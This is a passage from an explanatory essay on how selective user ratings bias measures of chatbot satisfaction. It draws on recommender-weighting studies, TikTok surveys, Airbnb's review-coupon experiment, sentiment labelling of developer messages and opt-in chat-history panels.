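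Schnabel and colleagues show how selective ratings can reverse a comparison. They took a film dataset, filled in the missing ratings artificially so that they knew all the true values, and then hid most of them, with low ratings the most likely to disappear. One imaginary recommender mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another made the same mistake with four-star films:

| | Mistakes one-star films for five-star | Mistakes four-star films for five-star |
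|---|---|---|
| True average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Error in the visible ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Error after weighting | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The worse recommender looked far better in the visible ratings because most of the films it got wrong were among the hidden ones. Weighting corrected this completely, but the researchers knew the exact chance that each rating would be visible because they had set it themselves.

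With real data, someone has to estimate those chances. Schnabel and colleagues tried two methods. On the Yahoo songs, they used a small set of random ratings, much as Marlin and colleagues had, and reduced the average prediction error by 30%. For data from 290 people shopping for coats in a simulated online store, they predicted who would rate what from recorded details such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. This reduced the error by 7%. The second method needs no random ratings but assumes that nothing unrecorded matters. The datasets differ too much for these results to show which method is better.

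Park and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they inferred Samsung customers' missing ratings. Newer methods use a few unbiased ratings to correct weights estimated from biased ones. According to *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), unbiased ratings are few because they are costly.

### Classifying a reference sample

A company can find out how common a behaviour is without ratings by drawing a random sample of general traffic and running the same classifier on it as on the rated conversations. Microsoft's uniform sample of Copilot conversations is one such sample. The company sets each conversation's chance of selection, so it knows that chance exactly, and selection doesn't depend on users' willingness to rate.

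The sample has to be large if the behaviour is rare. With a true rate of 1.9%, a random sample of 5,000 conversations would usually give an estimate within 0.4 percentage points of that rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, the same sample would contain five cases on average but could easily contain two or eight. To expect 100 cases, the company would have to classify 100,000 conversations, which is practical for a cheap model but not for human readers.

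Both samples need the same classifier, because a stricter or looser one on either sample would itself change the flagged share. The ratio of the two flagged shares then also gives an estimate of k. In the topic example, 3.8% of the rated sample and 1.9% of general traffic are flagged, so k is about 2. The company can report the 1.9% and still use the rated sample to find cases to read.

A reference sample removes selection bias but not the classifier's mistakes, so people still need to check some of its labels, including labels on conversations it didn't flag. A classifier also can't reliably judge from a transcript whether a user who typed nothing further was satisfied.

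### Asking users at random

To measure satisfaction, a company can pick replies at random and ask the users who received them for a rating. Users then decide only whether to answer, not which replies come up for rating. If 40% of those users respond and 80% of their ratings are thumbs-up, approval of all replies must lie between 32% and 92%. That range is still wide, but far narrower than 0.5% to 99.9%.

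People who answer such requests may differ from people who ignore them. TikTok runs surveys in its video feed that ask users whether they liked a video or thought it inappropriate, and Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, found that some users were much more likely to respond than others. They trained a model to predict each user's chance of responding, using inputs such as how many surveys the person had answered before, and weighted each answer by one divided by that chance.

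When Yu and colleagues tested a change to TikTok's recommendations, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44% without weighting and by 3.9% with it. They treat the larger fall as a sign that the method works, but wrong weights could also have changed the result. They also found that weighting improved their predictions for reluctant users, but they could check this only on reluctant users who had answered, and those who never answer could feel differently.

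Users may also tap anything to make a rating request disappear. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may be random. If a fifth of the answers are random taps, split evenly between the thumbs, and 90% of the others are thumbs-up, the positivity rate will be 82%.

### What paid reviewers added at Airbnb

An experiment at Airbnb shows who responds when a company tries harder. From April 2014 to May 2016, the company randomly divided holiday rentals that had no reviews into two groups. If a guest had not left a review about eight or nine days after checking out, Airbnb emailed a reminder. For one group of rentals, the email also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, analysed the results for about 655,000 rentals:

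| | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who left a review | 24.17% | 37.01% |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.41 |

The fall of 0.07 stars looks trivial because it mixes the new reviewers with those who would have written a review anyway. If the coupon didn't alter what that second group wrote, the average among the guests who reviewed only because of the coupon can be calculated:

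(37.01 × 4.41 − 24.17 × 4.48) / (37.01 − 24.17) ≈ 4.3 stars

About 49% of the extra reviews gave five stars and 36% gave four, while only 4% gave one or two. Fradkin and Holtz conclude that the coupon mainly attracted reviews from guests with mediocre experiences and cheaper stays. Similarly, a small reward for rating chatbot replies might bring in users who found a reply acceptable and would otherwise not have rated it.

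Of the guests offered the coupon, 63% still didn't write a review, and their stays were more likely to have led to a complaint to customer services than the stays of guests who did. Among the reviewed stays, the complaint rate was about the same with the coupon as without it. The coupon therefore reduced the bias towards enthusiasts but left many of the worst stays without a review.

Estimating the average rating for all guests offered a coupon again requires an assumption about those who still didn't leave a review. If they felt like the guests who needed a coupon to leave one, the average would be about 4.33 stars. If they were unhappier, as the complaints suggest, it would be lower. Without any assumption, it could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.8 stars.

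Airbnb's reviews are public, and guests may go easy on a host they have met, so the effect may differ in size for private ratings of a chatbot. But the same experimental design would work well there. A company could send one random group of users a plain request for a rating and offer another group a small reward as well. If the reward raised the response rate and the share of positive ratings stayed the same, the company could be somewhat more confident that users who don't respond hold similar opinions to those who do. If the positive share fell, the company would know that the plain requests had overstated satisfaction, and it would have a minimum estimate of the overstatement among the people it could persuade to respond.

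### Reading satisfaction from users' messages

Implicit feedback doesn't require users to click a rating. In the Google coding-assistant study, only 2% of conversations had a thumbs rating, whereas Nam and colleagues could look for sentiment in about 67%. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each of the developer's messages after the first as positive, neutral or negative, and treated the label as a judgement of the reply just before that message.

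The 67% is the share of conversations with a follow-up message to read, not the share in which a developer expressed an opinion:

| Turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|
| Negative message | About 7% |
| Positive message | About 1% |
| Neutral message | About 75% |
| First message, with no earlier reply to judge | About 17% |

Sentiment still provided far more data than thumbs did, but it also has selection biases. The method leaves out the third of conversations in which the developer sent only one message, so it misses people who got a perfect answer at once or gave up at once. It also can't measure the final reply in any conversation, because no user message follows it. Nam and colleagues sampled only developers who had made more than ten requests in the nine weeks, which excludes anyone who tried the assistant briefly and abandoned it.

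Developers also had more reason to complain than to praise, since a complaint could get them a better answer. This probably explains why negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Chatterji and colleagues found the reverse among ChatGPT users, with more than four good interactions for each bad one by July 2025. The two studies used different classifiers and covered different users, so neither ratio can be taken as a general level of satisfaction.

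Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Bad replies may make conversations longer, because people keep trying. But a longer conversation also gives the user more chances to write something negative. A researcher who compares tasks by their share of negative conversations could therefore mistake long tasks for frustrating ones.

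The classifier also made errors. It tended to label pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers added a step to separate them from the developer's own words. In a check of 50 turns per category, its labels matched the human verdict for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If these percentages refer to the classifier's own labels, as the sampling suggests, about a quarter of the turns it labelled neutral were not neutral. Those turns would make up about 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% in which it detected an opinion.

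Even the frequency of implicit feedback depends on how it is defined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, along with outright complaints. The researchers labelled 34 random WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Across full conversations, their automatic method found only 36% of the actual cases, and 61% of the messages it labelled as feedback were correct.

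Implicit feedback is somewhat related to what users do later. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, although the correlation was weak (0.15). Sentiment is therefore useful for finding frustrated users and bad replies. But using it instead of thumbs to estimate overall approval only replaces people who like to click with people who like to comment, and neither group is a random sample of users.

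### Opt-in panels

Researchers outside the companies can't draw a random sample of general traffic, but they can ask people to share their whole chat history. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations for the year to June 2026. Its published figures are based on 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Whole histories include the dull conversations nobody would rate, which largely removes the bias from users choosing when to rate. The sample is still biased towards people willing to let researchers see their chats.

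The panel also shows that implicit feedback is limited once researchers look beyond the talkative users. Only 19% of conversations about politics contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answer. In the rest, even a reader of the full transcript would have to guess what the person thought.

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid a smaller panel of 300 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. Of these, 61% were men, 44% were aged 25 to 34 and only four were 65 or older. Donors also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in the WildChat dataset would have met those conditions, so the rule can exclude nearly all casual users.

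Researchers can weight a panel to match the population's age and sex, but this works only if those characteristics explain why people joined. Rethink Priorities' adjusted online samples gave representative results for questions such as presidential approval. But in *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, the organisation warns that people in online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and background, which would inflate estimates of how many people use ChatGPT.

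People may also behave differently if they know researchers will read their chats. WildChat's users knew this before they typed anything. Most of the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected took place before the donors heard of the study, which should reduce the problem. Donors could still have declined to take part because of what their history contained, or deleted some chats before donating.

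Health was the most common subject in both panels, at 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers data and 10.1% in the donated histories. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the researchers recruited people in different ways and in partly different countries. But if people with embarrassing medical questions avoid all such studies, both figures will be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

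Panels could also show how a person's rated conversations differ from their unrated ones, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about thumbs ratings. OpenAI's export lists the replies the user rated, and Karnam and colleagues offered donors an extra dollar for that list, though they were studying other questions. If the donors rated 2% of conversations, as Google's developers did, and all of them shared the list, the 138,231 donated conversations would include about 2,800 rated ones. A researcher could run one classifier on all the donated conversations and calculate k directly for any fairly common behaviour. A few frequent raters might supply most of the 2,800, so the calculation would be more reliable in a panel of tens of thousands of people, if they shared their ratings too.
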